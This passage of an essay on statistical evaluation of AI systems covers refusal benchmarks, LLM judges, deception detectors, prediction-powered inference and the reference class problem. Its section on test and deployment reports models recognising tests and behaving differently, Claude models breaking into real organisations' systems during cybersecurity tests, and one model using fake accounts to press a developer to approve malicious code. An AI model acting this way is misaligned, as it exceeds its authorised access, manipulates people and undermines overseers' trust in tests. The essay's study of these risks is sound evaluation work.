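A set of harmful requests should differ from ordinary conversation, so this is less damning than it may appear. For a catastrophic risk, the benchmarks should be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. It is therefore unclear how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

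For common kinds of misuse, records of real conversations can at least correct the mix. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of benchmark prompts that a model does not refuse by the share of real requests that fall into that category:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, taking the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their inputs and formula give:

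| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

(The paper gives about 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two categories, which do not follow from its formula.) The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the exposures differ by a factor of about 800. A company deciding which category to work on would learn little from the refusal rates alone. It would also have to consider severity, because one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than thousands of sexual ones.

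As with any reweighting, the estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests in that category. This may not hold if real requests are vaguer or come in the middle of a long conversation.

### Test and deployment as two groups

Reweighting also fails if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Here, the two groups compared for measurement invariance are the model under test and the same model in use. Evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is in a test, does not by itself break invariance. If a model notices every test but behaves the same, its scores carry over to deployment.

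If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more trials of the same kind help little. Suppose it recognises 800 of 1,000 test prompts and always behaves well on those. If the test finds no failures, only the other 200 prompts provide evidence about ordinary use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, instead of 0.3%. If the model recognises all 1,000, the test sets no limit. An evaluator seldom knows which situation applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

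Published figures on evaluation awareness are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that any such claim state the test conditions, the total number of cases, and how the researchers scored them.

Test conditions can also make a model behave worse than it would in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model might attack a computer it has been told is simulated but not one it knows is real. The incidents undermine the assumption that testers can safely observe bad behaviour in a test, but they are weak evidence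 of how often the same models would break into systems in ordinary use.

Anthropic's search for similar cases shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access and contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar or greater severity. Four in 481 million is fewer than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts come from situations where a model had no opportunity to do anything of the kind.

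The rate was very different in a test where the opportunity was always present. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

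Nine out of 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. This is a serious finding for anyone planning to give the model a similar task with internet access and no safeguards, but it does not estimate the rate for a customer who uses a safeguarded model to summarise contracts.

Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested, and both explanations predict the same test scores. The difference matters to a buyer because better training would make the newer models safer in use, while greater test awareness could leave them no safer than Mythos 5.

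*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same difficulty about alignment benchmarks in general. Companies report results on them, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Repeating the benchmark cannot settle this, so evaluators need tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from that work itself.

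### Questionnaires about values

Asking a model about its values takes less work than observing its behaviour, but the answers are useful only if they predict that behaviour. Two studies suggest that the answers mostly do not predict it.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then a task related to each. The models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving, and advised people facing moral dilemmas. One model could not follow the task instructions, which left 16.

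Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a senior job. The moral questionnaire's correlations with behaviour were negative or weakly positive.

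An evaluator who checked only whether the questionnaires agreed with one another would have judged them sound. The paper suggests that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, invariance fails between the questionnaires and the task, whether or not the model recognises either as a test.

Each questionnaire had only one task, and 16 models are few for estimating a correlation. Some answers were also unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. Such instability would normally pull a correlation towards zero, so it does not readily explain a negative one.

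One possible defence of questionnaires is that these particular ones were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested that defence with questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 responses on the same five traits that the questionnaire covered.

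Across the five traits, the average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by AI judges, so they were not simply noise. They were reliable enough that accurate self-descriptions would have correlated with them at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait.

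Caution is the trait of most interest to a safety team, and the one that people rated most consistently. The correlation between people's ratings of caution and the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded.

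The highest correlation was for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). Even a true correlation of 0.40 would mean self-description accounts for 16% of the variance between models, so it would poorly predict any one model's verbosity.

The questionnaire's scores were highly consistent, but again reliability did not guarantee validity. To find out how cautious a model is, evaluators should collect its answers to realistic requests and have people rate them.

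### From tests to high-stakes settings

Developers combine many kinds of evidence when they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to build its case about misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across most settings is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low.

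These last two claims need different evidence. Misalignment in nearly every context should show up in many tests, so a good average result is strong evidence against it. Misalignment in only certain contexts can leave the average almost unchanged, just as the joint-account customers barely affected the average for the bank's chatbot. The report lists among its limitations that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

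Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

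The two sides gave the same rating, but their reasons have different implications for the next model. If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, a more capable model trained in the same way may also be safe. But if it is low because the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the conclusion weakens as models become more capable.

The doubt about the methods can be put in Kaur's terms. Suppose an assessment would return a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it is higher. A "low" rating then reduces the odds of a higher risk by only a third. Anthropic can reply that it has several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, which together are stronger than any one alone. This is a good reply if the sources can fail separately. But if several of them depend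 on a model behaving the same under test as in use, a model that recognises tests could make all of those wrong at once, and Kaur argues that more such sources would then add little information.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is therefore an independent judgment of Anthropic's argument, but the reviewers ran no new tests of the models.

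## Automated judges and detectors: sound rankings, unsound single verdicts

Evaluators now leave much of their grading to AI. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that its filter picked out in a search for incidents, because there were too many for people to read. An automated judge is usually a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two. A detector flags individual outputs that look deceptive, harmful or faulty. Such a tool can rank two systems correctly and still be wrong about a large share of their outputs.

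### How errors cancel in a comparison

Suppose System A answers 80% of questions well and System B 75%. A judge marks their answers and is wrong 30% of the time, failing 30% of good answers and passing 30% of bad ones. If a system's true pass rate is q, the judge will report

observed pass rate = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This gives 62% for System A and 60% for System B. The judge has shrunk the gap from 5 points to 2, but the better system is still ahead. With 20,000 answers per system, the standard error of the gap is about 0.49 points, so the 2-point gap is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 answers per system, the standard error would be 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. A marker who was always right would get an equally clear result from only about 2,300 answers per system.

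Marking more answers does not make any single verdict more reliable. The judge fails 7,600 of System A's 20,000 answers, but 4,800 of those are good, so a "fail" is wrong 63% of the time. A "pass" is wrong only 10% of the time. The rates differ because most of System A's answers are good.

The comparison works only because the judge makes the same errors on both systems. Suppose System A writes tersely and the judge dislikes this, so that it fails 35% of System A's good answers instead of 30%. System A's observed pass rate is now

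0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 30% = 58%

System B still gets 60%, so the better system scores four standard errors lower. This fault resembles differential item functioning (DIF), except that it lies in the judge rather than the test item. Collecting more answers would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Translation metrics at two levels

Machine translation researchers have long measured accuracy at both levels. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, tests programs that score translations. At the system level, it checks whether a program agrees with human raters about which translation system is better. At the segment level, it checks whether they agree about which of two translations of the same passage is better. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give results for both:

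| Program | What it looks at | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source text and translation | 0.849 (rank 1) | 0.489 (rank 18) |
| Claude 4 | Source text and translation | 0.833 (rank 2) | 0.352 (rank 31) |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity in meaning to a human translation | 0.791 (rank 4) | 0.558 (rank 1) |
| chrF | Strings of letters shared with a human translation | 0.789 (rank 4) | 0.554 (rank 2) |
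| Sentinel-cand | The translation alone | 0.572 (rank 16) | 0.494 (rank 17) |

The two levels use different measures, so only the ranks can be compared between columns. GPT-4.1 was among the best programs at choosing between translation systems, but on single passages it did slightly worse than a program that isn't given the text being translated.

YiSi-1 and chrF had an advantage because, unlike GPT-4.1, they could compare each passage with a human translation. Lavie and colleagues were also surprised that such simple programs did so well at the segment level. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts and long passages, which left fewer passages to score than in earlier years. Human ratings of single passages are also noisy, which lowers every program's segment-level agreement with them.

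A metric's errors can differ between systems because some developers train their translation systems to score well on a particular metric, which then overrates those systems. When Lavie and colleagues removed systems that might have been trained this way from the same data, the system-level score of COMET-22, a widely used metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's score hardly changed. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

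Different metrics can also give conflicting scores to the same passage. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) correlated the scores that different metrics gave to the same paragraphs. A GPT-4.1 judge and the metric xCOMET had a correlation of 0.57 for translations from Czech into Ukrainian, but −0.01 for translations from English into Bhojpuri, an Indian language, so at least one of them must have been unreliable on single Bhojpuri paragraphs.

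A good system-level result therefore supports only some uses. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues show in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters reach highly competitive system-level correlations with human judgments. A translation agency could use one of these models to choose between two translation systems, but it would need the segment-level figures to decide which translations it can send out unread.

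### Language models as judges

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) evaluated AI judges at both the population level and the per-case level on the same data. They took 4,000 votes on nine models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Five AI judges then compared the same pairs of answers in both orders. If a judge chose a different model when the order changed, the researchers counted a tie.

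They measured agreement on single votes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also ranked the nine models, which form 36 pairs, by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes. For a subset of 500 comparisons, they repeated the judging twice more:

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Pairs ranked differently from voters (of 36) | Same result all three times |
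|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 80.7% |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 4 | – |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed poorly with individual votes but ranked the models almost exactly as voters did. Luna's ranking was not much better than a random one, which would put 18 pairs of models in the wrong order on average. Before the study, Han and Kim predicted that rankings would hold when the judge changed, but the results did not support this.

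The kappas are low partly because each comparison had only one user's vote, and that user may have preferred an answer that most people would consider worse. Mathematics avoids this problem because answers are right or wrong. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), judges often exceeded 80% accuracy on single mathematical answers and consistently ranked models by their performance. They could still be wrong about nearly one answer in five, and the paper advises against relying fully on single verdicts.

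The differences in ranking come partly from preferences for particular developers' models. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than voters did. Voters had ranked the three Anthropic models last, so this preference pulled Luna's ranking away from theirs. Flash-Lite scored Google's models 0.155 higher than voters did and Anthropic's 0.110 lower, which mostly exaggerated the voters' own order. Some of that exaggeration may only mean that Flash-Lite is more consistent than individual voters. But if part of it is a real preference, Flash-Lite might do much worse at ranking a set of models in which Anthropic's were the best.

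More verdicts helped only when the judge was suitable. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where voters clearly preferred one model to the other. With just 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite and Haiku each reliably reproduced that preference on 22 pairs. Luna failed on 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts per pair. A company choosing a judge would therefore learn more from a small set of human labels than from thousands of extra verdicts.

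The study covers only nine models, and agreeing with voters is not the same as being correct. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. But other studies also found that judges' rankings sometimes fail. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that judges' rankings of models on marketing ideas typically correlated with human rankings at 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' rankings were robust on many datasets but not all.

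A high correlation between rankings may not help someone choose between two good systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper about search engines, points out that including more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector has no average to fall back on when someone acts on each alarm. Suppose a company runs a detector for deceptive answers on 100,000 transcripts, of which one in 1,000 is deceptive. The detector catches 95% of deceptive transcripts (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of honest ones (its specificity):

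true alarms: 95% of 100 = 95

false alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999

share of alarms that are true: 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

About ten of every eleven alarms are false, although the detector classifies 99% of transcripts correctly. That accuracy is lower than the 99.9% a program would achieve by never raising an alarm.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common deception is. If one transcript in ten were deceptive, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be true, compared with 99% in a test set that was half deceptive. Developers often build balanced test sets, so a company has to recalculate this share for its own traffic.

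The detector is still very useful for deciding what to read. Reviewers could find 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading only the 1,094 flagged ones instead of all 100,000. But if the company automatically suspended every user with a flagged conversation, it would suspend 999 users because of false alarms, assuming each conversation came from a different user.

When a set of cases is lopsided, a judge can also reach high agreement while missing every case that matters. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had an AI judge label 54 outputs from a small safety test on several questions, such as whether the model had complied with policy and whether the output posed a visible risk. The judge's agreement with Reynolds's own labels ranged from 66.7% to 98.1%, depending on the question. Yet it correctly labeled none of the outputs that Reynolds had marked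 as risky, even though it could see what each item was meant to elicit.

Since 46 of the 54 outputs complied with policy, a judge that called everything compliant would have scored 85% on that question. The study is a small pilot with provisional labels from one person, so it can't show how often judges miss risky outputs in general. Reynolds also cites an experiment that gave judges altered definitions of safety. The judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average, although applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. A company whose policy differs from the definition of safety a judge learned in training may therefore get wrong verdicts on the cases where the two differ.

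Larger tests of detectors come from translation. Lavie and colleagues checked whether scoring programs could pick out catastrophic translations, those a human rater scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if a program catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86% and the best program 74%. For Egyptian Arabic, the human scored 98% and the best programs 84%.

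The Arabic figure is less impressive because a program given only the source text, without the translation, scored 76%. It probably scored this high because so many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic. If 61% were, flagging every translation would give an F1 of 76%. For Russian, even the second human scored only 13%, so the two raters seldom agreed on which translations were catastrophic. The programs' scores may also be too high, because the researchers chose each program's alarm threshold to give the best result on the same data.

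### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers have built many detectors for deceptive and harmful output, including some that use a model's internal activity. They often report an AUROC above 0.9 on their test sets. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the detector separates the two groups perfectly.

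AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it cannot show what share of alarms will be true. The detector whose alarms were 91% false had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the scores of good and bad transcripts each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, its AUROC is a nearly perfect 0.998.

It also averages over every possible alarm threshold, including those nobody would use. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 can therefore behave very differently on the company's transcripts:

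- Detector X scores 90% of the deceptive transcripts above every honest one, and scores the other 10% no differently from honest ones. It can catch 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts without a single false alarm.
- Detector Y scores every deceptive transcript above 95% of the honest ones but below the other 5%. It can't catch any without first flagging 4,995 honest transcripts, so at most 2% of its alarms are true.

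A detector needs a threshold to give a verdict, and the best threshold may change with the data. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, compared two translation detectors with similar AUROCs. One had a slightly higher peak accuracy, but only within a narrow range of thresholds, while the other was nearly as accurate over a much wider range. They preferred a wide range for their own system because they had to set its threshold on older data and did not know whether it would suit the new translations. A company that tunes a detector on last year's transcripts likewise risks choosing a threshold that doesn't suit new ones.

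WMT introduced a task in 2026 that tests such verdicts directly. A program must decide whether each translation is free of errors and so publishable without further checks (WMT26, 2026). The organisers score the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error and both kinds of correct verdict. It is 0 for a program whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect one. The deception detector would score about 0.29, which gives a much better idea of how reliable its alarms are than 99% accuracy or an AUROC of 0.998.

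### Judging again

One possible remedy is to run the judge several times on each output and take the majority verdict. If a judge has a 30% chance of error on every output and its errors are independent across runs, a majority of five verdicts will be wrong only 16% of the time. But if it is always wrong about the same 30% of outputs, the majority will be wrong about them too. Flash-Lite gave the same result every time in Han and Kim's repeats, so a majority vote would not have corrected any of its errors.

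Consistent errors can make a judge look good. Truong and Koyejo note in *AI Measurement Science* that a judge can consistently prefer whichever answer comes first without a reliability analysis detecting it. Swapping the answers exposes this preference because it changes the order that causes the error. In Han and Kim's study, the result stayed the same after a swap in 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons, depending on the judge. They counted the rest as ties, which stops a preference for position from deciding the result but doesn't show which answer was better.

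Han and Kim found that using several different judges helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. When three judges from different companies all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Unusual votes could explain much of this gap, since good judges will all disagree with an eccentric voter. The majority verdict of all five judges was also no better than the best single judge.

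A second judge is more useful for exposing a bad judge than for finding an error both judges share. On the 23 pairs with a clear winner among voters, Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 and was right about only 7. When Han and Kim accepted only conclusions that Luna and Haiku shared, 7 of 8 were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one. Without human votes, an evaluator could not have found that error by comparing the two judges.

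The same applies to checking a detector's alarms. If a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors reviewed the 1,094 alarms, it would confirm about 90 true ones and 10 false ones. The share of true alarms would rise from 9% to 90%. But if both detectors flag honest transcripts that mention lying, the second check would remove few of the false alarms.

### Correcting the average with human labels

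Human labels can correct a judge's bias without anyone having to know where it comes from. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few human labels with a large number of automated scores. People label a random sample of outputs, the judge scores both that sample and all the other outputs, and the evaluator calculates

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

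The last part uses the judge only to check whether the sample was easier or harder than the rest. The number λ sets the weight of this adjustment, and it should be higher for a judge that agrees better with people.

Suppose people label 500 of System A's answers and pass 79% of them. The judge that is wrong 30% of the time passes 59% of the same 500 answers and 62% of 20,000 others, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. The best λ for this judge is about 0.27, which gives

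79% + 0.27 × (62% − 59%) = 79.8%

The judge alone would have put System A at 62%, when the true figure is 80%. The judge's bias appears in both of its averages, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. As long as the sample is random, the estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the judge is.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used PPI to estimate the average difference between two translation systems. They took six datasets with complete human ratings, repeatedly hid most of the ratings, and checked whether each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true difference. With an LLM-based metric alone, it did only about 30% of the time. Those intervals were narrow because they accounted for chance but not for the metric's bias. The PPI intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and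 were narrower than intervals based on the human ratings alone.

When unlabelled outputs are plentiful, the share of human labels saved by using a judge is approximately the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves about 36% of the labels. For a comparison on the same inputs, the relevant correlation is between the judge's score differences and the human score differences.

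For the judge that is wrong 30% of the time, the correlation on System A's answers is only 0.33, which saves about 11% of the labels. To measure the 5-point gap between Systems A and B as precisely as before, an evaluator with 20,000 answers from each would need about 2,100 human labels per system instead of 2,300. The judge's verdicts alone showed the same gap without any human labels, but only on the assumption that the judge made the same errors on both systems. Han and Kim cite a more general proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that correcting a judge's bias can't save more than half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

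PPI also has trouble with rare failures. A random sample of 500 of the company's transcripts would probably contain no deceptive ones. The company could instead have people read some flagged and some unflagged transcripts and weight the results. But if they read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and found no deception, then by the rule of three, the deception rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 0.3%. That would be about 300 missed transcripts, three times as many as the detector caught.

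PPI can correct the average exactly, but it doesn't change any individual verdict. The judge wrongly fails 4,800 of System A's 20,000 answers and wrongly passes 1,200. PPI corrects the pass rate for the net error of 3,600 answers, or 18 percentage points, without identifying any of the 6,000 wrong verdicts. If the answers were students' essays, a school could report an accurate pass rate and still fail 4,800 students who should have passed.

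The human labels do show how far to trust each kind of verdict. Once the school knows that 63% of "fail" verdicts are wrong, it can have a teacher reread every failed essay. The teacher would read 7,600 essays instead of 20,000 and correct the marks of all 4,800 students who wrongly failed, though the 1,200 who wrongly passed would keep theirs. The school could also use the labels to train a better judge, or to decide how low the judge's confidence must be before a teacher takes over.

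## When the group figure is the best guide to a single case

A group average can be a better guide to a single case than a small local sample, even though averages can mislead in many ways. Suppose the clinic tries its triage model on 20 of its own patients, and the model chooses the right level of urgency for 14 of them, or 70%. At other clinics, the same model is right for 90% of patients. With only 20 local patients to go on, 90% may well be a better forecast for the clinic's next patient than 70%.

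### One case, many groups

A probability for a single case usually comes from how often something happened in a group of similar cases, called the reference class. But every case belongs to many groups, and their rates can differ. The model might be right for 95% of patients under 40 but only 70% of patients with chest pain, and the next message might come from a 30-year-old with chest pain. Both percentages are correct, and the clinic may have no record of young patients with chest pain.

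John Venn discussed this reference class problem in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, although many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out that someone who calls the 70% a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the world should constrain that belief.

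Narrowing the group to fit the case more closely soon leaves too little data. The clinic will find no patients who match this one in every respect. If it settles for a partial match, it has to choose which respects matter, and different choices give different answers. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid prediction methods can give the same person very different risks because they use different risk factors.

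The basic argument for taking group figures seriously is that someone who rejects an average because "my case is different" will usually replace it with a figure from another group, often a small one that nobody has defined. The objection is reasonable if they can name a better group and have enough data about it.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the problem also shrinks when someone has many predictions to make. Suppose two programs forecast, for each patient, the chance that the triage model will be right. For 1,000 patients, one program forecasts 90% and the other 70%. The clinic can check how often the model was right for those patients. If it was right 72% of the time, the first program's forecasts are too high for this group, and its developer can correct them. Repeating the check and correction wherever the programs disagree will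 leave two programs that seldom differ by much. But if they disagree about only one patient, a single outcome can't show which forecast was better.

### What "the probability for this case" can mean

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) examines whether one person can have a risk of their own, using the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of other exams that Karl fails, the share of other students who fail statistics, or the share of attempts that Karl would fail if allowed to resit statistics repeatedly. For an AI model and a test item, these correspond to the model's failure rate on other items, other models' failure rate on this item, and this model's failure rate on repeated runs of this item. The three rates can differ and all be correct, because each uses different information.

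Dawid also explains that a forecaster can reasonably apply a group's rate to one of its members if the forecaster has no information that distinguishes them, so that shuffling their names would not change the forecast. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and it doesn't require the members to be alike. Students differ in ability, but an outsider who doesn't know which ones are more able has no reason to put Karl's chance of failing at anything other than the overall failure rate. A teacher who knows that Karl is unusually bright should give a lower figure, although the overall rate is still correct for the group.

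Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with forecasts for single cases and testing them against what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of those days. This is called calibration, and it is too easy to achieve on its own. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated. Dawid therefore requires the forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as days that follow a dry one. Any two forecasters who use the same information and meet this requirement must eventually give almost the same probabilities.

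A body of information nearly determines the probabilities, but only in the long run. A forecaster could change the probability for any one day and still pass. No method can guarantee forecasts that will pass whatever the weather turns out to be.

"The probability for this case" can only mean a probability given certain information. Dawid says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things". If one forecaster gives a set of patients a 40% risk, a better-informed forecaster may give some of them 10% and others 80%. Both can be right as long as the second forecaster's figures average 40%. In the same way, 90% can be the right figure for a manager who knows only that a patient uses the clinic, but the wrong one for a nurse who has read that patient's message.

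A tester can estimate a model's pass probability on a single item by rerunning the item, but only if they know the right answer. The clinic could run the model fifty times on a new patient's message, but it can't score those runs until a doctor has established how urgent the case is.

As a forecast takes more details into account, there are fewer past cases to check it against, so more information is not always better in practice. Dawid suggests that courts might sensibly restrict forecasts to a few simple characteristics, which would make the figures less precise about the individual but possible to verify.

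### The dispute over violence risk scales

Courts and psychiatrists face this choice when they decide whether to release a violent offender. Many use a scale that combines facts about the person into a score and shows how often people with similar scores reoffended. One, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth, 41 of 116 people (35%) reoffended.

In 2007, the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke published 95% intervals for the group and for an individual in each category. For the fifth category, the interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual. They concluded that the margins for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless". In their *Authors' reply* (2007) to critics, they stressed that such scales help decide matters of life and death.

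Both intervals come from a formula that Wilson published in 1927. For a proportion p observed in n people, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the margins of error are 27% and 44%. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated the margins for an individual by keeping p at 0.35 and setting n to 1.

Several researchers objected, including Hanson and Howard. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The formula describes what a sample of n people reveals about the rate in the group they came from. With n set to 1, it shows at most how little one person's outcome would reveal about the group, not what that person's risk is. Even that reading fails here, because the observed rate in a sample of one can only be 0% or 100%,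 not 35%. The formula is also inaccurate for tiny samples. If the true rate is 20%, a supposed 95% interval from one person contains it only 80% of the time.

The error is easier to see in a card game that Hart, Michie and Cooke used as an illustration. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Their method gives a margin of 12% to 99% for a single deal. But anyone who knows the deck knows that the chance is exactly 75% on each deal, even though the outcome is uncertain. Applied to the triage model, the same method would turn a well-established 90% into "between 17% and 100%" for each patient.

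Imrey and Dawid show that no formula could have produced valid margins from these data, because they contain only one outcome per person. The data would look the same whether everybody had a 60% risk of reoffending or 60% of people were certain to reoffend and 40% never would. The same problem arises with benchmark items that a tester runs only once. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine from repeated attacks, but nobody can release the same offender repeatedly to measure that person's risk.

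The critics are therefore right about the statistics, but part of the worry remains. A risk of 35% may be accurate and still leave a judge unsure what to do. Detaining all 116 people in the fifth category would have meant locking up 75 who did not reoffend. Imrey and Dawid reply that a scale can benefit society and offenders as a whole if courts use it to distinguish high-risk groups from low-risk ones. That is a good reason for a court system with thousands of cases to use the scale, but it is less convincing as an answer to any one of those 75 people.

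Imrey and Dawid also accept several objections that don't depend on the faulty margins. A scale may not work in a community unlike the one where researchers developed it, and it may become outdated as rates of violence change. Some scales rest on very little data, including one based on 90 people, of whom 16 reoffended. Two scales can put the same person in different categories, with no objective reason to prefer either. These objections all concern whether the group figure is accurate and relevant, which researchers can investigate.

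### Formulas against experts

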